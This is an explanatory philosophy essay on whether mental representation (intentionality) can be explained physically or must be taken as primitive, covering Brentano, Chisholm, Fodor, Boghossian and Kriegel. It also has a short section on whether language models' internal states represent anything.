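# Whether mental representation must be explained or can be taken as primitive, and what follows for AI systems

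## What it is for a mind to represent something

Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge. Her belief is about the fridge and its contents, which are outside her head, and it can be right or wrong. Philosophers call this feature of minds *intentionality*, or representation, and they also find it in perceptions, memories, hopes and desires. The nearest everyday word is "aboutness", but Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, accepts it only as a first approximation, because the name "Zeus" also has intentionality even though there is no Zeus for it to be about.

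If Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge, the *content* of her belief is that there is milk in the fridge. The content determines how the world must be for the belief to be correct, which philosophers call the belief's *accuracy conditions*. Anna's belief is correct if the fridge has milk in it. If her flatmate Ben finished the milk at breakfast, her belief has the same content but is false, and she *misrepresents* the fridge. Few things in nature seem able to misrepresent. A puddle under the fridge is evidence of a leak, but if it came from a spilled glass, the person who inferred a leak made the mistake, not the puddle.

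Anna may also want there to be milk in the fridge. This desire has the same content as her belief but relates to the world differently. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, describe the difference as one of "direction of fit", meaning that a belief succeeds by fitting the world, while a desire succeeds when the world comes to fit it. An unfulfilled desire isn't an error, so most of the argument about representation concerns beliefs and perceptions, which can be wrong in a straightforward sense.

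### Two differences from physical relations

Anna seems to stand in a relation to the fridge when she thinks about it, much as she does when she leans on it. The two differ because people often think about things that do not exist, while nobody can lean on a nonexistent fridge. In *Perceiving* (1957), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm uses the example of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived in a tub and went looking for an honest man. Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there had never been one, but he could not have sat in his tub unless it existed.

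A thought about something that does not exist is not necessarily a misrepresentation. Morgan and Piccinini give the example of the belief that Elvis is dead, which is true even though it concerns someone who no longer exists. They also show that such thoughts matter for explaining behavior. Suzy goes to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis. Her desire helps cause her trip, and it seems to do so because it is about Elvis, even though he is not there to cause anything himself.

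The other difference is that a belief about a thing under one description does not always carry over to another description of it. If Anna leans on the fridge, and the fridge is the most expensive thing in the flat, then she leans on the most expensive thing in the flat, whether she knows it or not. But in Chisholm's example, most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was the man in command, and nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, even though Eisenhower was that man. The standard example is older and comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, and a rational person who has not learned this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

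Frege's solution was to distinguish the thing a thought refers to from the way the thought presents it. Most philosophers have kept some version of this distinction in their notion of content. According to Speaks, they commonly hold that two expressions can have the same reference but different contents, and that an expression's content determines its reference, if it has one. This accounts for both differences. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" share a reference but differ in content, while "Zeus" has a content but no reference. But Anna's belief is presumably some state of her brain, and nothing so far explains how a brain state comes to have content at all.

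### Brentano's thesis and Chisholm's sentences

The modern debate goes back to the German philosopher Franz Brentano, who wanted to give psychology a subject matter of its own. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he found it in intentionality. He claimed that every mental phenomenon includes something as an object within itself. When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. He also claimed that only mental phenomena have this feature, writing that "no physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it."

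Brentano's own phrase was "intentional inexistence", and many later readers have taken it to be about unicorns and other things that do not exist. Tim Crane argues in *Brentano on intentionality* that they misread him. "Inexistence" means existence *in* the mental act. Brentano thought at the time that science studies only appearances, such as colours and sounds, and that the object of a mental act was an appearance of this kind, contained in the act itself. In *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, Crane adds that unicorns cannot have prompted the idea, because Brentano introduced it without distinguishing existent from nonexistent objects of thought. Brentano took up the puzzle about nonexistence later, in an appendix of 1911. He observed that a thinker must exist while the thing thought of need not, and concluded that thinking might be only "quasi-relational", meaning that it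 resembles a relation in a certain respect.

Chisholm turned the thesis into a claim about sentences. He proposed three marks, any one of which makes a simple sentence "intentional":

- The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything answers to it, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes. "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails, because it implies a tub.
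- The sentence contains a clause that could stand as a statement, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes.
- Swapping one name or description for another of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood, as with Eisenhower.

On Chisholm's version of the thesis, people never need such sentences to describe what is merely physical. To describe believing, wanting or perceiving, they need either such sentences or special terms they would not otherwise need. The clause about special terms covers attempts to avoid such sentences by rewording them. For example, instead of reporting that a man takes something to be a deer, one could report that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which has none of the three marks. But nobody needs "deer-inclusive" to describe rocks or rivers, so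 it is one of these special terms, and the rewording is not a counterexample to the thesis.

People also describe machines in intentional sentences, but Chisholm argued that these can be translated without loss into sentences that aren't intentional. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" becomes a statement about which slip comes out when someone presses which keys. He thought no such translation was available for what we say about the man and the deer.

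Chisholm examined what he considered the most promising attempts to define meaning without appealing to belief, including one by the logician Rudolf Carnap. Carnap proposed, roughly, that the meaning of a word for a speaker is the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose that Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and is willing to call it *Hund*. The fox has then met the condition, so the definition makes foxes part of what *Hund* means for Karl, even though he has simply made a mistake. The definition could be amended to count only what holds more often than not, but if Karl has seen only one fox in his life and mistook it for a dog, the amended definition implies that the fox does not fall under his word *Fuchs*, though it does. The repair that works is to ask what Karl must *believe* about the object before he applies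 the word, but belief is the notion the definition was supposed to avoid.

Chisholm examined a few candidate definitions and found each inadequate, which doesn't prove that no definition could succeed. But he did establish a test that any better definition must pass. An account based on what causes a word or thought must still distinguish the cases in which the speaker is right from those in which he is wrong, without relying on the concepts of belief or meaning.

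The three marks themselves have held up less well. Knowing is surely an intentional state, but if Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline, then Cicero did denounce him, so the report lacks the second mark. Reports of seeing fit the marks even less well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example that if Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan at Woodstock, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, who is the same man, whatever Hendrix believed about it. The marks can also appear where there is no intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that sentences about laws of nature can also become false when one term is swapped for another that happens to apply to the same things. Yet a law of nature is not about anything in the way a thought is.

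The logical behaviour that Chisholm's third mark picks out is called *intensionality*, with an s. It is a property of sentences. A sentence is intensional if replacing a term in it with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Intentionality, with a t, belongs primarily to minds. Reports of beliefs are usually intensional because beliefs have intentionality, but the counterexamples about seeing and about laws of nature make it unsafe to infer either property from the other. Intentionality is also easily confused with intending in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't require a plan or a purpose. The term descends from the Latin *tendere*, and it pictures a mind as aimed at things the way a bow is aimed at a target. Anna's intention to buy milk has intentionality because it is about buying milk, but her belief about the fridge and her memory of last summer have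 it too.

### Original and derived intentionality

An obvious objection to Brentano's thesis that only mental things have intentionality is that written words have it too. Suppose Anna writes "There is milk in the fridge" on a slip of paper and sticks it to the door for Ben. The note is about the fridge and can be false, but it isn't part of anyone's mind. Anyone who holds the thesis has to explain how a piece of paper can have intentionality.

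The usual reply is that the marks on the paper mean something only because people who write and read English use them to express what they think. Philosophers therefore call the note's intentionality *derived* and that of Anna's belief *original*. Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, defines a representation as derivatively intentional if and only if it represents at least partly because some other representation does. This definition lets Oreffo amend Brentano's claim by making *nonderivative* intentionality the mark of the mental, so that notes, maps and pictures are no longer counterexamples.

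Speaks sets out the best-known attempt to explain how language gets its meaning from thought, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice and has two steps. First, the belief Anna intends to produce in Ben, by way of his recognising that intention, determines what she means by her note. Second, what people in the community mean, or would mean, by using English words determines what those words mean. Critics object that people also use words when they think to themselves, with no audience to influence. The details remain in dispute, but there is wide though not universal agreement that language gets its meaning from thought in some such way.

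The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived representation, arguing that natural selection produced the kind called original. His objection is strongest if "original" means "owing nothing to anything else". Oreffo's definition requires only that original representations not borrow their content from other representations. Natural selection shaped Anna's brain, but it does not represent anything, so it has no content for her beliefs to borrow. Her beliefs may still owe their content to natural selection in some other way, and several theories of representation hold that they do.

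Instruments are less clear-cut than notes. The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the level in the tank whether or not anyone reads it, so its link to the fuel does not depend on a convention, unlike the link between the word "milk" and milk. If the needle sticks at full while the tank runs dry, drivers will call the gauge wrong. But it is hard to see what makes it wrong, rather than merely stuck, except that its makers put it there to show the level and drivers rely on it for that. One might think, then, that the possibility of error comes from the gauge's users, even though its link to the fuel does not.

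### Language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next. To write, the program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It does this with a neural network, a series of layers that turn lists of numbers into further lists of numbers using billions of stored values called weights. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights over an enormous amount of mostly human writing, so that the word that actually came next receives a higher probability. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on scores that reward good ones. The model's *internal states* are the lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process a particular text. These change with every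 text, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers can record the internal states and alter them.

Suppose Anna tells an AI system that Ben has finished the milk and asks what she should buy. The reply means what its words mean in English, just as her message does. This would be true even if nothing inside the system meant anything. It is harder to say whether the numbers the system computes in producing the reply also represent anything. Some pattern among them might appear when a text describes an empty fridge and hardly ever otherwise. That pattern may have accuracy conditions of its own, so that the system is mistaken if the fridge is full. Or it may stand for an empty fridge only to the people who record and label it, as the written word "milk" stands for milk only to people who can read it.

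The fact that the model learned from human writing does not settle whether any meaning its states have is second-hand. Anna also learned her language from other people and picked up many of her beliefs by reading, yet her beliefs don't have their meaning second-hand, as a note on a fridge door does. The answer depends on what makes a state represent something, which need not be the same as how the state came about.

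So the question about the machine depends on an older question about what, if anything, makes Anna's belief a belief about the fridge. One answer is that something must make it so, and that a satisfactory theory will explain what that is in other terms, such as causes, biological functions or consciousness. The other is that representation is basic, and that a mind's ability to represent things needs no such explanation to be real.

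## What it means to call representation primitive

Philosophers who call representation primitive, or basic, may be making different claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

*Conceptual primitivism* is the view that the concept of representation can't be defined in simpler terms, the way "bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried man". *Explanatory primitivism* is the view that psychologists may explain what people do by citing what their mental states represent, without first showing what representation consists in. The philosopher Tyler Burge defends a view of this kind, drawing on the science of perception. *Metaphysical primitivism* is the view that no further facts make a mental state represent what it does. If Anna believes that there is milk in the fridge, for example, no further facts about her brain, her history or her surroundings make her belief a belief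 about milk. Saul Kripke considered a similar view about what people mean by their words, and thought it desperate.

Some ordinary examples show that the three claims come apart:

- **Water.** People had the concept of water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and it is hard to define in simpler terms. "The clear liquid in rivers and lakes" leaves out muddy water and would let in any liquid that looked the same. Yet water is H2O. The concept may resist analysis even though chemists can say exactly what the stuff is.
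- **Money.** Economists explain rising prices by the amount of money in circulation, and they don't first translate "money" into the terms of physics. They would struggle to, since coins, banknotes and bank records have little in common physically. But money has a rough definition, as whatever people generally accept in payment, and a coin is money only because of other facts, such as what people do with it.
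- **Electric charge.** This is a usual candidate for a property with nothing beneath it. As far as physicists know, an electron does not owe its charge to anything else about it. One can still arguably define charge by its effects, as the property that makes things attract and repel each other in certain ways.

### Identity, supervenience and "in virtue of"

We need to distinguish three ways one thing can depend on or amount to another before we can say which theories of representation each form of primitivism excludes.

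The strictest is identity. "Water" and "H2O" are two names for the same substance. Someone who made an identity claim about representation might say that for a state to represent milk just is for it to stand in a certain causal relation to milk.

*Supervenience* is weaker. One set of properties supervenes on another if nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy has the same shapes as the original, because a painting's shapes supervene on how its molecules are arranged. But El Greco did not paint it, so being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on the molecules. Two notes reading "There is milk in the fridge" could also match molecule for molecule and still be about different fridges, if they hang on different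 doors. So what a note represents doesn't supervene on its paper and ink, though it may supervene on those together with the note's surroundings and history.

Supervenience, however, is only a pattern in how things vary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an early worry that it might indicate that one thing determines another without being the determining relation itself. For example, two circles that differ in area must also differ in radius, and vice versa, so each property supervenes on the other. But area and radius can't each make the other what it is. Philosophers therefore now tend to say that one fact *grounds* another, or that the second holds *in virtue of* the first, a relation that runs in only one direction. A table is solid in virtue of how its atoms hold together, not the other way around.

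Conceptual primitivists can accept all of these connections. Someone who thinks that "represents" has no definition can still think that representing milk is identical with some causal relation to milk. Explanatory primitivists can accept them too. They deny only that psychologists must wait until someone has established one. Metaphysical primitivists deny that representation holds in virtue of anything else, so they must also deny that it is identical with any causal or biological property that holds in virtue of simpler ones. But they can accept supervenience. A basic law of nature might tie what people represent to their physical condition and surroundings, so that the two never vary separately. Metaphysical primitivists who say this would have to accept that the law itself has no further explanation.

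Jerry Fodor, who insisted that representation must be explained, used all three notions in one sentence, which Segal quotes in *Keep Making Sense*. Fodor wrote that intentional properties can only be real "in virtue of their identity with" non-intentional properties, and added in brackets that supervenience on such properties might be enough. A metaphysical primitivist can accept supervenience, so the bracketed condition does not by itself rule out metaphysical primitivism.

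A person can reject metaphysical primitivism about representation without explaining representation in physical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a theory on which consciousness grounds intentionality. Some who accept this theory may think consciousness itself is basic, which would make them primitivists about consciousness rather than representation.

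### Basic, unreal or beyond us

A primitivist about representation thinks that it exists, which separates the view from W. V. Quine's. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, recalls that Quine accepted that people can't do without talk of belief and desire in daily life but called it an "essentially dramatic idiom", not something from which to make real science. Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody could translate such talk into terms that do not mention meaning or belief. Chisholm concluded that minds have a feature that nothing else has, while Quine concluded that serious science should do without the idiom. Harney, in *Intentionality, relations and objects II*, describes the "irreducibility theory" as holding that intentionality is "what it is and not another thing", meaning that we can neither reduce nor eliminate it. A primitivist can reasonably ask why representation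 should be considered unreal for lacking a more basic explanation, since nobody thinks electric charge is unreal for that reason.

Metaphysical primitivism also differs from the view that representation has an explanation which humans cannot understand. A dog will never understand why the fridge hums, but the hum has an explanation. People might be similarly unable to understand how their own minds represent things, as Colin McGinn has argued about consciousness. On that view, some facts make it the case that Anna's belief is about milk, whereas according to metaphysical primitivism there are no such facts. If either view is true, attempts to explain representation will keep failing, so a record of failure does not favour one over the other.

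There is some evidence of how many philosophers favour the view that representation is primitive. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of the questions asked what grounds intentionality, and PhilPapers' *Grounds of intentionality* gives the answers of the 717 who responded to it:

| What grounds intentionality | Accept or lean towards |
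|---|---|
| Causes or functions ("causal/teleological") | 34.73% |
| Interpretation ("interpretational") | 15.06% |
| Nothing further ("primitive") | 13.67% |
| Consciousness ("phenomenal") | 12.55% |
| Role in reasoning ("inferential") | 9.48% |
| Agnostic or undecided | 14.64% |

A further 6.56% accepted a combination of views. Primitivism is therefore a minority view, but about as popular as any rival except the causal and functional theories. Some caution is warranted about these figures, because 717 is less than a tenth of the 7,685 philosophers the organisers wanted to reach. Most of those 7,685 were regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to PhilPapers' *Target Population*. The word "grounds" also suggests metaphysical primitivism, but someone who thinks only that the concept has no definition might have chosen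 "primitive" too. An explanatory primitivist could consistently have chosen any of the answers.

### Why the concept might be basic

Jacquette (2011), in *Intentionality as a Conceptually Primitive Relation*, argues that because definitions have to stop somewhere, finite thinkers who can analyse concepts at all must have some concepts they cannot analyse, from which they build the rest. He considers the advantages of counting intentionality among these primitive concepts. The argument makes it likely that some concepts are primitive but doesn't show which ones, so a primitivist needs a further reason for choosing intentionality.

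Chisholm (1984), in *The Primacy of the Intentional*, takes thought as primitive for a practical reason. We can explain what words refer to in terms of what people think, or the reverse, and Chisholm proposes to choose whichever gives the simpler scheme of concepts. He starts from thought, leaves the concepts of attributing, considering and endeavouring undefined, and uses them to define others. To believe something about oneself is to attribute a property to oneself directly. To believe something about another person is to attribute to oneself a property that involves that person. For example, Anna believes that her flatmate finished the milk if she attributes to herself the property of having exactly one flatmate, who finished the milk. Chisholm eventually defines reference this way too, so that the German word *Pferd* refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses.

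If Chisholm's scheme works, we can define many concepts using a few undefined intentional ones. But leaving a concept undefined doesn't show that nobody could define it. Geometers can leave "point" undefined in one system and define it in another.

Jacquette gives a stronger reason in a later paper, *About Nothing* (2013), where he appeals to a dilemma he finds in Chisholm's earlier work. A proposed reduction of intentionality must either leave something unexplained or rely at some point on an intentional concept. Carnap's definition of meaning did the second, since the repair that dealt with Karl and the fox brought back the concept of belief. Jacquette admits that the dilemma leaves open whether some future science will do better, but he thinks it puts a heavy burden of proof on those who expect a reduction, and that they have produced only promises so far.

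Jacquette's 2011 paper weighs primitivism against a criticism by Fodor, and the reply about the burden of proof in *About Nothing* applies to anyone who, like Fodor, expects a reduction. It is a fair reply to someone who claims that a definition must be available. But Fodor's demand in the sentence quoted above is about properties, so one could grant Jacquette that the concept is primitive and still ask what property in the world it picks out.

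### Textor's reading of Brentano

Brentano made intentionality the mark of the mental but wrote little about what it is. Textor (2017) offers an explanation in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*. On his reading, Brentano thought that people get each of their concepts either by combining concepts they already have or by noticing something their perceptions have in common. They can define a combined concept by taking it apart again, but for a concept drawn from perception they can only go back to examples. No definition of red will help someone who has never seen anything red, and Brentano thought that no definition of thinking would help someone who had never noticed himself thinking.

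Textor concludes that Brentano's famous formulations, such as that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself", are instructions for noticing something, not definitions. Since Brentano thought nobody can attend to a mental act while it is going on, the reader has to recall one and then look for the feature the words point to. Textor compares Brentano to a wine taster who asks whether you notice a hint of hay. The wine has no hay in it, but the question helps you pick out a flavour you were already tasting.

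This reading would protect Brentano from several standard objections. If "has an object" were a definition, digestion would seem to qualify, because in digestion something is digested. An infection is *of* the ear, and a magnet's power to attract iron is in a sense directed at an attraction that may never happen. None of these is a counterexample if Brentano is only giving advice about where to look. The drawback is that if Anna examines her bad mood and finds that it isn't about anything, Brentano can only ask her to look again, and it is unclear what would settle their disagreement.

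Textor illustrates the view with Franz, who knows every physical fact about mental acts but has never paid attention to his own because he has been busy with brain scans. When he finally does, he notices something new. Franz resembles Mary in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white world, and who learns something when she first sees red. Jackson concluded that there are non-physical facts. Textor uses Franz to argue only that people need to attend to instances of the mental to grasp the concept.

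In a book of the same year, Textor also attributes to Brentano a stronger claim, which Kriegel calls revelation in *The Epistemology of Intentionality*: when we attend to our mental life, our experience fully reveals the nature of intentionality to us. If the concept has no analysis, an informative theory of intentionality is impossible. Revelation would also make such a theory unnecessary, because experience would already have shown us what intentionality is.

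### The open question

Kriegel argues that the concept of representation has no analysis, and he models his argument on one that the philosopher G. E. Moore made about goodness. Suppose someone doubts that Jimmy is a bachelor, and you convince her that he is an unmarried man. She can't sensibly go on to ask, "Yes, but is he a bachelor?" Now suppose you convince her that democracy has various features, such as making people happier. She can still sensibly ask, "Yes, but is democracy good?" Moore thought this question would stay open whatever features you named, and concluded that no combination of them defines goodness.

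A similar argument applies to intentionality. Suppose we learn that milk in the fridge caused a certain state of Anna's brain, that the state has the biological function of tracking milk, and that it sends her to the fridge when she wants some. We can apparently still ask whether the state has the directedness we find in our own conscious thoughts. If that question stays open for every list of such facts, no such list defines intentionality.

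The argument is weaker than it looks, because a question can stay open when the correct definition isn't obvious. A child who can recognise circles may sensibly wonder whether all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, even though that is how mathematicians define a circle. The claim that the question would stay open for every possible list is also a generalisation from the lists that philosophers have tried.

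### Parts that only thought can separate

Kriegel doubts that Brentano was a primitivist in Textor's sense, partly because Textor relies on two passages that Brentano never published himself. Brentano's student Alfred Kastil composed the text containing one of them from Brentano's drafts, twenty years after Brentano's death. Kriegel's main reason is that Brentano analyses intentionality at length elsewhere.

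The analysis depends on a distinction between two kinds of part. A door can exist without its house, but the surface of a wall can't exist without the wall, and we can separate the two only in thought. Kriegel calls parts like the surface *notional constituents*. For Brentano, an intentional state has at least three: the mental act, its object, and its mode, such as hoping or believing. We notice them by varying one at a time. Hoping for ice cream has the same object as liking it, but a different mode. If the hope is for a holiday instead, the mode stays the same and the object changes.

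Kriegel reconciles this with the passages that Textor cites by distinguishing perceiving from noticing. Someone may see all nine letters that flash up on a screen without having time to notice that one is a K. Similarly, we are always aware of our own experiences, but it takes effort to notice that they are directed at things, and more effort to notice the constituents of that directedness. On this reading, direct acquaintance with intentionality is indispensable but incomplete, and Kriegel concludes that neither primitivism nor revelation is strictly true.

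Kriegel's conclusion about primitivism depends on what counts as an analysis. We can teach someone what a bachelor is by using "unmarried" and "man", because she can understand both words without having the concept of a bachelor. Kriegel admits that we can't do this for intentionality. An intentional object isn't a kind of object, any more than a toy soldier is a kind of soldier, and we can understand what one is only if we already grasp intentionality. So Brentano's analysis doesn't break the concept down into simpler ones that we could have had first, and a conceptual primitivist only has to deny that such a breakdown exists. Kriegel's account does refute the idea that philosophers can say nothing about a primitive concept.

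### From the concept to the thing

Even if the concept of representation has no analysis, that alone would tell us very little about representation. Nobody could have discovered that water is H2O by analysing the concept of water, and for centuries people could sensibly have wondered whether it was. Kriegel observes that philosophers who identify intentionality with a natural relation, such as a causal one, have offered their theories as discoveries of this kind. The open-question argument therefore doesn't count against them. And if Stephen Stich and Stephen Laurence are right that hardly any everyday concepts have definitions, the concept of representation isn't unusual in lacking one.

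A primitivist could reply that mental representation differs from water. We know water by its look and taste, which leave its chemical nature hidden. But according to the thesis of revelation, experience fully reveals the nature of representation. If so, there is no hidden nature for scientists to discover. Any causal or biological relation that was part of that nature would show up when we attend to our thoughts, and none does. The primitivist could then conclude that representation itself is primitive, and not only our concept of it.

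The reply depends on the case for revelation, which is weak. Textor supports it by comparison with colour, quoting Mark Johnston's remark that when he sees the setting sun, he seems to have something about its nature revealed to him. But an experience can seem to reveal a thing's whole nature without doing so. When we look at a blue cup, we don't notice how its surface reflects light, but its colour may still depend on that. Kriegel's own account also gives some reason for doubt. If it takes hard work to notice the constituents of intentionality that are available to introspection, our failure to notice any others is poor evidence that there are none. Someone who thinks that representation is basic in the world, and not just in our concepts, needs an argument about representation itself.

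## The argument that representation must be explained

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that representation can't be basic in the world. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he imagined physicists completing their list of the ultimate properties of things. He thought that spin and electric charge might be on it but that aboutness surely wouldn't, because "intentionality simply doesn't go that deep." His reasoning has three steps:

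1. The physicists' final list of irreducible properties will not include aboutness.
2. Every real property is on that list, or is identical with properties on it, or supervenes on them.
3. So if aboutness is real, it is identical with, or supervenes on, properties that do not themselves involve aboutness.

Fodor put the conclusion more briefly: "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else."

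If aboutness is not really something else, the same premises imply that nothing is about anything. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, call this view *intentional irrealism*. If it were true, in their example, Lincoln would never have wanted to free the slaves, so no such desire would have caused him to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Fodor thought that the collapse of our ordinary psychology of belief and desire would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species", and he proposed his own theory of content to help prevent it.

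### The physicists' list

It is hard to imagine physicists listing aboutness next to charge. As far as anyone knows, only complicated things such as brains represent anything, and brains consist of the same particles as rocks. But a metaphysical primitivist can agree that the physicists' list will leave aboutness out, because physicists don't study beliefs and might leave it out even if it were basic. If Fodor instead meant a list of every basic property, whoever discovers it, then he assumed what he needed to prove when he said that aboutness won't be on it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that everything real must come from what physicists find.

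Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, asks why anyone should believe that claim, and finds no obvious answer. He rules out the view that intentional properties are identical with physical ones. A common reason for rejecting that view is that creatures with very different brains could presumably share a belief. Fodor's premise must then rest on supervenience, so Fodor needs an argument that nothing is real unless it supervenes on physical properties.

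In some areas, we can tell that one kind of property supervenes on another just by thinking about the concepts. Suppose Anna says that it was wrong of Ben to finish the milk but fine for Carla to do so, and insists that the two cases don't differ in any other way. Anna hasn't understood the word "wrong". Boghossian accepts that moral properties supervene on other properties in at least this limited way. But he denies that we can establish anything similar for properties in general, or for representation in particular. Someone who believes in immaterial souls might think that two physically identical people could have different thoughts, and might be mistaken about this without misunderstanding the word "thought".

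### The comparison with valence

The history of science may support Fodor's premise even if reflection on concepts doesn't. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that scientists have done well by looking for physical explanations of the notions they use, and his main example was chemical valence. An element's valence is a number that indicates how its atoms combine with others. Potassium has a valence of +1 and sulphur −2, so two atoms of potassium combine with one of sulphur. Chemists used valences to predict compounds long before anyone knew why the elements had them. Early in the twentieth century, scientists explained valence by the structure of atoms.

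Field asked what would have happened if every attempt at such an explanation had failed. Chemists could still have "defined" valence with a list that gave the right number for each element, but the list wouldn't have explained anything. Field thought that scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or *physicalism*, the doctrine that all facts have an explanation in physical terms. His own concern was with words, and a list that pairs "France" with France and "Germany" with Germany doesn't explain how names refer to countries. Field remarked that if such lists were enough, we could make witchcraft compatible with physicalism by listing every witch with her victims, as long as the number of spells was finite.

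The comparison gives us a good reason to look for an explanation of representation, but it doesn't show that representation is unreal if we haven't found one. Chemists were right to rely on valence for decades without an explanation, and Field himself thought that scientists should resist giving up a notion while it remains useful. Explanatory primitivists ask for little more than to be able to rely on representation in the same way.

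Field also treated physicalism as a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. Its predecessor was mechanism, the doctrine that all facts have a mechanical explanation. Physicists tried to explain electromagnetic fields by the mechanics of an invisible "ether", and eventually gave up. They accepted the fields as basic and dropped mechanism, rather than concluding that the fields were unreal. If representation resisted explanation for long enough, scientists might likewise accept it as basic and drop physicalism, but Fodor's second premise rules this out in advance.

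Physicists accepted electromagnetic fields as basic partly because Maxwell's equations described precisely how the fields behave. Metaphysical primitivists have no comparable laws relating contents to brain states, so the precedent is less encouraging for them in this respect.

### Making the dependence intelligible

Suppose we accept that what people represent supervenes on the physical. Fodor thought this obliged him to state, without mentioning meaning or representation, sufficient conditions for one thing to be about another. It isn't obvious why it should, since people often know that two things vary together without knowing why.

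Boghossian offers a reason to think that representation must be explained. If beliefs supervene on the physical, then for every belief there is a physical condition that guarantees it. Some arrangement of molecules, for example, guarantees the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell. We should find this puzzling, because arrangements of molecules and opinions about baroque music seem to have so little in common. The shapes in El Greco's painting aren't puzzling in this way, because anyone who knew where all the molecules were could work out the shapes. A reductive theory would make belief more like the painting by identifying a clearly physical property that we could recognise as sufficient for having the belief. Without such a theory, Boghossian thinks, the supervenience of the intentional on the physical is "hopelessly mysterious", and we shouldn't accept it. He also argues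 that one popular kind of theory, based on the information that mental symbols carry, is unlikely to succeed.

Boghossian's two points are compatible. Nobody has shown that we must accept supervenience, but anyone who accepts it needs a theory to make sense of it.

Some philosophers reply that dependence doesn't always need an explanation. *The Emergent Mind*, a dissertation that attempts to revive an older view called emergentism, gives a strict account on which explaining the dependence would require proving the facts about minds from the physical facts, using mental words only in principles we can know without observation. Emergentists such as C. Lloyd Morgan held that minds supervene on the physical and have effects, but that the dependence is mysterious and we must accept it with what the philosopher Samuel Alexander called "natural piety".

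Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, similarly argues that some supervenience relations are brute, meaning that nothing explains them. *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* defends the more surprising claim that a physicalist can accept some relations of the kind Moore believed in. Moore thought that a thing's goodness depends on its other features without being identical with any of them. Terence Horgan had argued that physicalism leaves no room for such dependence.

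Metaphysical primitivists can fairly reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, since the most basic laws of physics have no explanation either. But those laws are few and general. If each belief had its own unexplained link to a physical condition, one for a belief about Lully and another for a belief about milk, there would be an enormous number of basic links, each involving something as complicated as a brain. Primitivists would do better to propose a few general principles from which all the particular links follow.

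However, general principles stating which physical conditions are sufficient for which contents would closely resemble the theory Fodor wanted. The two sides might even accept exactly the same principles, but they would still disagree about whether the principles describe what representation is or are basic laws connecting it with something else. So a metaphysical primitivist can't avoid Boghossian's puzzle just by calling the dependence brute. She needs some idea of what the general principles are, or she must give up the claim that representation depends on the physical in any regular way.

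### Content as a cause

Anna believes there is milk in the fridge, wants some, and opens the door. We would normally say she opens it because of what she believes and wants. But a neuroscientist could presumably trace the movement of her arm to electrical and chemical changes in her brain, and those changes would seem to have the same effect whatever they were about. Meaning sometimes makes no difference in this way. If Anna shouts "Milk!" and wakes the baby next door, the baby wakes because the shout is loud, not because of what it means.

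The philosopher Fred Dretske often gave this worry as a reason for seeking a naturalistic account of belief and desire. Stich and Laurence quote him as saying that, if beliefs and desires aren't causally relevant to behaviour, he fails "to see why it would be worth having them." The worry seems especially serious for metaphysical primitivists. If content were identical with a physical property of Anna's brain, it would cause whatever that property causes. But if it is something further, the physical properties seem to be enough to cause her behaviour without it.

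But a reduction might not help. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet on which each of us has an atom-for-atom copy. Suppose Anna believes that her flatmate Ben finished the milk. Her copy's belief is about Ben's copy. Since the two women's brains match exactly, something outside their brains must determine which man each belief is about. A reductive theory might appeal to each woman's past dealings with her flatmate. But content would then depend partly on past events and distant objects, and it is no easier to see how these could help to move Anna's arm now. The worry therefore also applies to many of the theories that primitivists reject.

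Stich and Laurence reply that we accept many causal claims of the same kind. If an original Picasso sculpture falls on a man and kills him, being crushed by an original Picasso caused his death, even though an exact copy would have killed him too. Similarly, Anna's belief about Ben can cause her to complain, even though Anna's copy makes the same sounds because of a belief about someone else.

This shows that a belief can be a cause, but not that its content makes any difference, since it made no difference to Henry that the sculpture was by Picasso. Stich and Laurence grant, for the sake of argument, that content makes no difference, and suggest a substitute. We can define a property shared by everyone who believes that Ben finished the milk and all their atom-for-atom copies. Anna and her copy both have this property, which depends only on what is inside their heads, so it could help to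 cause what they do.

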